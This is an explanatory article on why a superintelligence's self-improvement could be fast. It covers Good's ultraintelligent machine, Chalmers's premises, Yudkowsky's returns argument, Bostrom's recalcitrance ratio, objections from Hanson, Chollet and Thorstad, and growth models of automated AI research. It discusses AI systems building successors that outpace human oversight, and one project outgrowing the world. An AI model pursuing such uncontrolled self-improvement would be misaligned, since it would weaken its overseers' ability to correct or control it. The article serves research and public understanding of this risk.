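# Why a superintelligence's self-improvement could be fast: the argument from computing power, data and connected devices, and the evidence for it

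## The claim and its parts

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system builds a better AI system, which is in turn better at building the next one. Some researchers think this process could improve AI far faster than human developers can. They call the result an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. It could lead to a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at practically every intellectual task.

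A superintelligence's self-improvement could be fast partly because much of what it needs already exists. Data centres hold the computing power, companies have gathered vast amounts of data, and networks link computers, phones and machines across the world. An AI that could build improved versions of itself would not have to wait for anyone to provide these things.

As of December 2026, the process is partly under way. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published in November by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. No company has fully automated its research.

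### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to start designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point.

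The version that people still quote came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted on organism.earth, a website that collects his quotations. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The fuller text on Bookmate adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

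This argument contains no estimate of speed. An explosion follows only if better machines arrive quickly and the designers improve at least as fast as the design work gets harder. Good gave no numbers for either condition. In the 1959 lecture he had a separate reason to expect a short transition. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. Later events count against that premise. Anthropic's staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code from 2023, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, about three years before the company showed its Claude model running an open-ended research project from end to end. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century.

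His definition is stricter than the loop requires. A machine has to be good at AI research to improve AI, but it doesn't have to surpass people at everything. Current versions of the argument start from this weaker requirement.

### How developers make and run an AI model

An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, compares to adjustable knobs. One family of open models came in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. A 2026 note in *Understanding AI* gives the example of a newer model that might have a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion of them for each token.

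Most of the models that matter for this subject are large language models. They learn from large collections of text and, according to the glossary of Harvard's Belfer Center, typically work by predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write a paragraph or a computer program, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Training sets the model's parameters. In pretraining, a computer gives the model a stretch of existing text, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Reinforcement learning can have a large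 effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen data after pretraining, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Inference is the use of a finished model. Each answer takes some computing power but doesn't change the model's parameters. A developer therefore pays for training once and can keep the finished model as a file. Unlike a company's best scientist, the model can be copied, and with enough suitable chips the developer can run a thousand copies, each as skilled as the original.

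### The chain of steps

Good's argument has a current form in a paper of September 2026 on the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, include university researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that are automating this work. They describe a mechanism with two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Spelled out, the chain runs as follows:

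1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Its developer copies it, at no more than the cost of running each copy.
3. The copies produce a better version, which replaces them almost at once.
4. The better version finishes the next round of research sooner, and the cycle repeats.

AI's ability to do AI research is developing in stages. First chatbots suggested code, then coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) wrote and edited whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. Anthropic still found large gaps between its models and people in choosing goals. Experts disagree about how far automation will go. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out where experts at a July 2025 workshop agreed and disagreed. Any work left to people limits how much research can speed up. If that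 work used to take a tenth of the total time and people do it no faster than before, research can speed up at most tenfold, however quickly AI does the rest.

Copying could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by dividing the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number that a day of research takes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The range is 2 million to 200 million if the token count per working day is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, and that every chip is used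 for research, which a company with customers to serve could not do. The copies might also duplicate one another's work, or the most valuable research might be hard to divide among them.

Replacing an AI system with a new version is quick because the new version is only a file. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues expect that, at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold in months or years. But a new version must first be trained, and training runs can last three months or more. Developers could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

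The last step is the least certain. A better AI researcher works faster, but the discoveries that remain may be harder to make. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Whether each round of AI research would be shorter than the one before depends on which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues express this balance as the returns to research effort.

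### The three enabling conditions

An enabling condition is something that must be available for self-improvement to be fast. The argument relies on compute, data and networked deployment.

Compute is computing power. Training compute produces new models. Experiment compute tests research ideas, usually by training and evaluating trial models. Inference compute runs finished models, so it determines how many copies can work at once. The copying step therefore depends on inference compute, while producing a better version depends on experiment and training compute. If a developer has a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same chips for experiments, each researcher has a hundredth of the experiment compute. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether limited experiment compute would hold back the loop.

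Models learn from data. AI needs data to become capable of research, and then again for each better version. This data includes text that people have written, demonstrations by experts, and synthetic data, which AI models produce. AI research is a favourable field for producing data, because an AI can change a piece of code, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, the answer may have to come from slower and more expensive work in the physical world.

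Networked deployment means that AI runs on connected computers and devices and can act through them. This helps with the replacement step because a developer can send a new version to many machines at once and collect the results of its work. It also lets AI carry out research directly. At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which the company says would normally take two to three days. Without that access, Claude could only have suggested things for the engineer to try.

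Self-improvement could still be slow with all three conditions in place if AI lacks the skill to use them or if further discoveries become too hard.

### One-off and recursive improvement

A single improvement, however large, is not recursive. Suppose an AI makes a company's training code run twice as fast. Research then speeds up once and stays at the new pace. To turn this into a loop, the company would have to use the saved compute to build an AI that is better at finding the next speed-up.

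Good drew a similar distinction in his 1959 lecture. He said that an organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. In "learning of type II", it improves how it modifies that procedure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current research, also argues that repeated optimisation alone is not enough. In limited settings, some AI systems have become better at producing their own later updates, but studies have not yet established self-improvement that accelerates reliably.

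Some writers use the term only for a process without people. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as the ability of a model to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Anthropic, which uses a similar definition, wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Speed depends less on full autonomy than on whether each generation of AI shortens the work on the next, because full autonomy is neither necessary for acceleration nor enough to guarantee it.

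### Software loops and hardware loops

AI can improve its successors through software or hardware. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and data, or more capability from the same amount. It comes from better algorithms, code, training data and research methods. Hardware progress means better chips and more of them.

AI already helps to design chips, and this kind of feedback is older than modern AI, since better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. But a new design has to be manufactured, and more capacity may need new factories and data centres. Chan and colleagues estimate that these manufacturing and construction cycles take years. By contrast, a software improvement can start contributing to the next one almost immediately.

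For this reason, the claim about speed is mostly about a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better software alone while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Such an explosion doesn't have to wait for factories to make new chips, but its main weakness is that its AI researchers must therefore fit their experiments into the compute that already exists. Software efficiency also has limits, and nobody knows how far away they are.

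### What counts as fast

Chan and colleagues give a worked example. Through software improvements alone, the amount of compute needed to train a model of a given capability now halves about every 4.5 months. They suppose that AI has taken over all AI research, that neither compute nor data runs short, and that returns to research effort stay at the average of some historical estimates. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. The total is

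4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At a constant pace, nine doublings would take more than 40 months. By the end of the 17 months, progress would be over ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This example counts time from when automation is complete. It assumes that progress starts at today's pace, which leaves out any jump that might occur when millions of AI researchers first go to work. But it also generously assumes that nothing runs short, and a lower return to research effort would lengthen the whole series or reverse it.

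"Fast" here describes progress in AI. Medicine or manufacturing might move much more slowly even with superhuman AI, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Philosophical arguments, like Good's, concern whether self-improvement would accelerate at all. Growth models express that question mathematically and use the history of research to estimate whether each round of improvement would be shorter than the last. Measurements of compute, data and connected devices are evidence about how many copies of the system could run, whether they could test their ideas and learn from the results, and how quickly a new version could spread.

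It is easier to test directly whether AI can do AI research. Researchers give AI systems research tasks and compare the results with those of human experts. Records from inside AI companies show how much real work AI has taken over and whether progress has sped up, but it is difficult to separate AI's contribution to any speedup from that of people and new chips. Forecasts cover every step in the chain, but they are judgements about the other evidence and cannot test any step on their own.

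## Philosophical arguments for and against a rapid rise

Good did not settle whether better designers would find the next design easier or harder. Several writers took up that question between 2010 and 2014, before large language models, and reasoned from what any software mind could do, such as run faster, copy itself or change its own workings.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's reasoning into numbered steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

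1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. Chalmers calls anything that would stop them a defeater. His examples include disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention.

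He supports the first premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain into software is not obviously extendible, because a more exact copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers have since improved language models in these ways, which fits the premise well.

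The third premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and each generation can build a successor at least 10% better than itself, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The argument works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries he called it the key issue.

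Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. He thinks this is perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

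Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example has two faults. It comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would hold up over many generations. Using it also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

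Chalmers's restatement of the argument can repair the second fault. It covers any ability that grows in proportion to the ability to create systems with more of that ability, and skill at AI research is a natural candidate. The first fault remains, because one episode cannot establish a trend.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment and asks how large the return is. An AI puts mental work into better algorithms, or into getting more and faster computers, and the return is a greater capacity for mental work.

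He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its key number, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

The reaction grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same k can give growth 1,200 times as fast if each round is shorter. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium, and he warns that Fermi understood neutrons better than anyone understands how to improve minds.

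He then describes what different returns would mean for AI:

- **Below 1, a fizzle.** Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that reinvested its gains would soon gain almost nothing more.
- **Slightly above 1, combustion.** The world economy already grows by reinvesting its inventions. AI would join in and gradually raise the growth rate.
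- **Far above 1, an explosion.** People have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

Yudkowsky adds evidence from biology for the last case. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking didn't require exponentially more evolution. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection may be a poor guide to engineering. In his fizzle scenario, AI does not replace most skilled mental work at a worthwhile cost. That now looks less likely, because AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies. But that code could be useful to the companies and still improve the next model only slightly.

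### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same problem as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, points out that the equation is true by definition. Any prediction has to come from claims about how the two quantities change.

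Bostrom's main claim is that once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, a point he calls the crossover, any gain in its intelligence adds to optimisation power.

A simple case shows how much the speed of growth then depends on recalcitrance, R. Suppose the AI does all the work and its optimisation power equals its intelligence, I, so that dI/dt = I/R. If R is constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If R rises in proportion to I, I/R stays constant, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table gives the results if the first doubling takes one year.

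| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 17 hours | 2 years |
| Stays constant | 1 year | 10 years |
| Rises with the square root | 23 years | 75 years |
| Rises in proportion | 512 years | 1,023 years |

An AI could therefore do all its own research and still improve very slowly. But optimisation power may grow faster than intelligence. If a better version needs less computing power, the developer can run more copies of it on the same chips. If doubling intelligence quadrupled optimisation power, intelligence would still grow exponentially even if recalcitrance rose in proportion to it.

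Bostrom's most dramatic illustration assumes that recalcitrance falls while people still contribute some of the work. The system's capacity doubles every 18 months before the crossover. Thorstad recounts that the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and that capacity has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months after the crossover. At 18 months the formula gives an infinite capacity, which is physically impossible.

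Thorstad disputes the assumption behind this curve. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, he argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. That suggests rising recalcitrance. Bostrom could reply that the past is a poor guide to what happens near human level, where new sources of improvement, such as unused hardware and unread text, might become available.

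### What digital minds could do that people cannot

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives reasons why optimisation power might rise quickly. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon from the same year, covers much of the same material and also includes copying and editing among AI's advantages.

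Speed is the simplest advantage. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Chalmers describes an extreme version, in which AI designs faster chips and then runs on them. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months, so the whole series ends within four years. But Sotala points out that the process could hit a bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build the computers.

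Extra processors don't always make a mind faster. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from n processors as 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work that they can do in parallel. If that share is 95%, a thousand processors make the work a little under 20 times as fast, and no number of processors could make it more than 20 times as fast.

Copying a mind avoids the two or three decades it takes to raise and train a person. Copies of one mind might also cooperate better than people do. In a large human group, each member can leave the work to others and still share the benefit. Minds with the same goals and no self-interest would have no reason to do this.

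A mind that can edit itself could experiment by making thousands of altered copies, testing them over a long period and deleting the ones that got worse. Better algorithms can improve performance more than better machines. On one production-planning problem, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000.

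Digital minds could also pool their experience. If a skill can be separated from the rest of a mind, one copy could learn it and pass it to all the others.

Today's AI models have some of these advantages more than others. They are easy to copy, and their developers can pool experience by training one model on the attempts of many copies. Editing them is harder, because a model's abilities lie in billions of parameters set by training rather than written by engineers. Sotala anticipated this problem, noting that most of the advantages on his list depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. If a mind is hard to understand and modify, self-improvement would have to proceed by trying out many related designs. That can still work, but each trial uses compute.

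### Hardware overhang and content overhang

Sotala and Bostrom both discuss resources that could already exist when human-level AI arrives. If software develops more slowly than hardware, there is a hardware overhang, in which the first digital minds have far more computing power than they need and can immediately run faster or in many copies. There is a content overhang if people have already written down much of what they know, because a machine that learned to read with understanding might absorb it in weeks. The two overhangs are older forms of the compute and data conditions.

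A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argued that developers would probably use up both internet data and cheap hardware before reaching human-level AI, because neither requires human-level intelligence to exploit. A developer building a human-level AI that reads very fast would probably have already let it read most of the internet. Developers would probably also have bought the cheap hardware earlier.

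This has largely proved true for content. Developers trained language models on vast amounts of text long before AI could do useful research. Today's models have already gained most of the benefit from this text that Bostrom imagined would come all at once.

The hardware overhang argument still partly holds. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can run a very large number of copies. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on this. But developers spent heavily on chips before reaching human-level AI, so a superintelligence is unlikely to begin on one small computer and suddenly move to thousands.

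Both overhangs are also one-off gains. They could make the start of a rise abrupt, but they can't keep it going.

### Intelligence and its environment

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to the whole idea of a rapid rise, arguing that intelligence depends on its environment. A human brain achieves what it does through a body, an upbringing, and the tools and knowledge of a civilisation. A better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. On this view, an AI cannot become superintelligent just by improving its own software.

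Chalmers had already given a partial answer. His argument needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. It doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. If the link is missing, which he calls a correlation obstacle, an AI might become extraordinarily good at programming but no better at science or diplomacy. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are linked to make an intelligence explosion interesting, but he leaves the question open.

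Chollet's objection is weaker against rapid progress in AI research than against a rapid rise in every ability, because an AI researcher's environment consists largely of code, data and computers, which a developer can give to every copy of an AI system. The objection still largely holds in fields that depend on slow physical experiments.

### Innovation across many contributors

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. In Yudkowsky's rough summary of this view, which Hanson has not confirmed as fair, progress comes from a great many contributors, and no single one produces more than a tiny fraction of the advances in computer science. The arrival of human-level AI would not change that, on this view. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in a series of essays in late 2008. Their later book contains the essays, a live debate from 2011 and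 Sotala's summary of the arguments.

According to Yudkowsky, Hanson also expects rapid change, with AI making the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. Hanson disagrees mainly about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

*Superintelligence 6* uses an example to show how hard it is for a company to speed up its own progress. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Hanson has similarly asked why other tools that help people build better tools, such as those the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed, did not set off an explosion.

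AI companies now have a stronger loop than this, because writing code and running experiments are a large part of AI research, while searching is a small part of an engineer's day. A company with millions of AI researchers would also have many contributors of its own. But it would still depend on chipmakers, power suppliers and outside research, so Hanson's objection applies well to any loop that needs new hardware.

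It also matters less for AI as a whole than for a single system. Yudkowsky asks whether returns could exceed the critical level for one AI "or a global population of AIs". If several companies learned from one another as they improved their models, progress could speed up without any one of them getting far ahead.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it, though he does not say that such a rise is physically impossible.

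Fast growth often ends, and Thorstad uses world population to show why nobody should extend a steep curve indefinitely. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. An intelligence explosion, however, only needs the acceleration to last for several doublings.

Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. Better researchers face this problem too, because it comes from the subject being studied and not from the researchers. Research on computer chips, drugs and farming shows the pattern. But Thorstad concedes that the problem may not be severe for research that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge.

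Defenders of rapid growth reply that the number of AI researchers may grow faster than the problems get harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* presents falling research productivity as a serious challenge to forecasts of explosive growth. It also reports Erdil and Besiroglu's counter-argument that growth can still accelerate if returns diminish slowly enough. The strength of the challenge therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, which can only be established by measurement.

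Bottlenecks could also prevent a rapid rise, because a process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest steps allow. Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of them would speed up at once. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. But Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that the quickest parts of AI development will be automated first, and that the resulting progress will shorten the slower parts. It attributes more of the progress in software to training and later improvements to trained models than to the physical collection of data. This makes a fast start more plausible, though software research would still have to wait for training runs and experiments.

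Physical limits matter mostly in the later stages of growth. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad is right that such limits will eventually slow any growth. But an intelligence explosion driven by better software doesn't need smaller transistors, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to the physical limit.

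Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields. From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors in leading circuits increased by a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This evidence depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers recognised the same difficulty in his own argument, which can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. For self-improvement, a more useful measure is how much sooner a better AI completes the next round of research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts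 provide.

### How long each round takes

Chalmers's premises, even if all are accepted, leave the speed of the rise largely open. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable and notes that some people would say days for the last step. Bostrom thinks a rise over minutes to years is more likely than a slower one, but he does not rule out decades or longer.

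The earlier example of 10% gains shows why the range is so wide. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That is about 12 years if each generation needs a three-month training run, 11 months if each takes a week, and seven weeks if each takes a day. With gains of 30%, it takes only 18 generations, or four and a half years with three-month training runs. The three premises are compatible with all of these timetables.

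## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Chalmers's premises do not specify how long each round of improvement would take. Researchers try to estimate this with growth models from economics, which explain how discoveries raise productivity even though new ideas keep getting harder to find. Applied to AI, the same equations give a condition under which self-improvement would speed up and a rough estimate of how quickly.

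### The basic equation

Most of these models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is software quality. One way to measure it is by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises.
- **E** is effective research labour, the amount of useful research work going on at one time.
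- **λ** (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate some of one another's work.
- **β** (beta) is how much harder discoveries become as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. This has the same form as Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance, but researchers can estimate λ and β from data. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate unless research labour increases.

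While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on the software itself. Suppose an improvement halves the compute that each AI researcher needs. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers, so E doubles whenever A doubles. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate becomes

c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as software improves. The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and fades if r is below 1.

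Chan and colleagues call the assumption that E = kA potentially questionable when software makes AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous. A very large number of mediocre researchers might never replace one brilliant researcher, so a gain in capability could be worth more than the equation implies.

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For example, r is 2 if efficiency quadruples while cumulative input doubles. If both have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

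### An accelerating case and a fading case

Chan and colleagues' 17-month example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.

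Halving λ to 0.70 reverses the result. The difference becomes −0.31, and each doubling cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, so the next one takes 24% longer.

| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 10.6 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 25 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 9.3 years |

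After 17 months, software in the accelerating case is about 500 times as good as at the start, compared with eight times in the fading case. Software in the fading case keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take 89% as long as the one before, and a tenfold speedup would take about three years instead of a year and a half.

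The doublings also can't keep getting faster forever, because if each took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. So r has to fall at some point, and the size of the explosion depends on how much software improves before then.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They measured research labour in each field by the number of different authors who had published papers in it.

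Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists them as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had earlier estimated 0.83 for computer chess.

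Counting authors is a weak way to measure research labour because it leaves out company researchers who don't publish and people in neighbouring fields whose ideas prove useful. This doesn't distort the estimate of r if the missing labour grows at the same rate as the number of authors. But if total labour grew twice as fast as the author count, r for language models would be 0.95 instead of 1.89.

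Other errors could bias the estimates in either direction. They come from years in which compute was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to software may have depended on more chips. But most leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including these would raise r. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, while the number of AI systems doing research depends on how efficiently trained models run. Ho and Whitfill say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence.

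The central estimates are therefore some evidence that full automation would lead to acceleration. They can't rule out the fading case.

### How quick and how big

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, extends the basic equation with a jump in speed when AI takes over AI research, a fixed supply of compute for experiments, and a ceiling on how good software can become.

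The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking, but progress speeds up by less because the AI systems work in parallel and share the same chips. With λ at 0.6 and thinking and experiments equally important, the model gives a speedup of about 15 times. Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range for software progress, from 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8.

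After the jump, r determines whether the pace rises or falls. The median of 1.2 comes from a long series of adjustments to a starting value of 1.4 for computer vision. The value rises to about 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements after pretraining, then falls to allow for fixed hardware and increasingly difficult discoveries. Several of these steps are guesses, which is reflected in the range of 0.4 to 3.6.

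At the median values, growth accelerates very slightly. The number of experiments doesn't increase, so extra thinking has less effect, and each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. In Chan and colleagues' example, which ignores the limit on compute, each doubling takes 76% as long.

The ceiling is based on a comparison with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning, while training the first fully automated AI researcher is assumed to take about 10²⁸. That leaves room for a ten-thousandfold improvement, give or take a factor of a hundred, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Better data and learning algorithms could then add a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance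 to the ceiling, and progress begins to slow.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They measured progress relative to the recent overall pace, half of which they attributed to software and half to compute.

| Progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
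| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump. Even if software progress becomes eight times as fast and then accelerates no further, one year brings eight years of software progress, which equals four years of overall progress in the model. A jump of that size would also shorten the fading series in the earlier table from 9.3 years to about 14 months. Ten years of progress in one year is much harder to reach, because it requires r to stay high and the ceiling to be far away.

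The jump could also be smaller than the model assumes, because weaker AI systems may make the easier discoveries before automation is complete. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a version in which the boost builds up over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, but that version also had a higher r and a more distant ceiling, to match its earlier starting point. They put little faith in the exact numbers and consider the distance to the ceiling especially uncertain.

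### Acceleration before full automation

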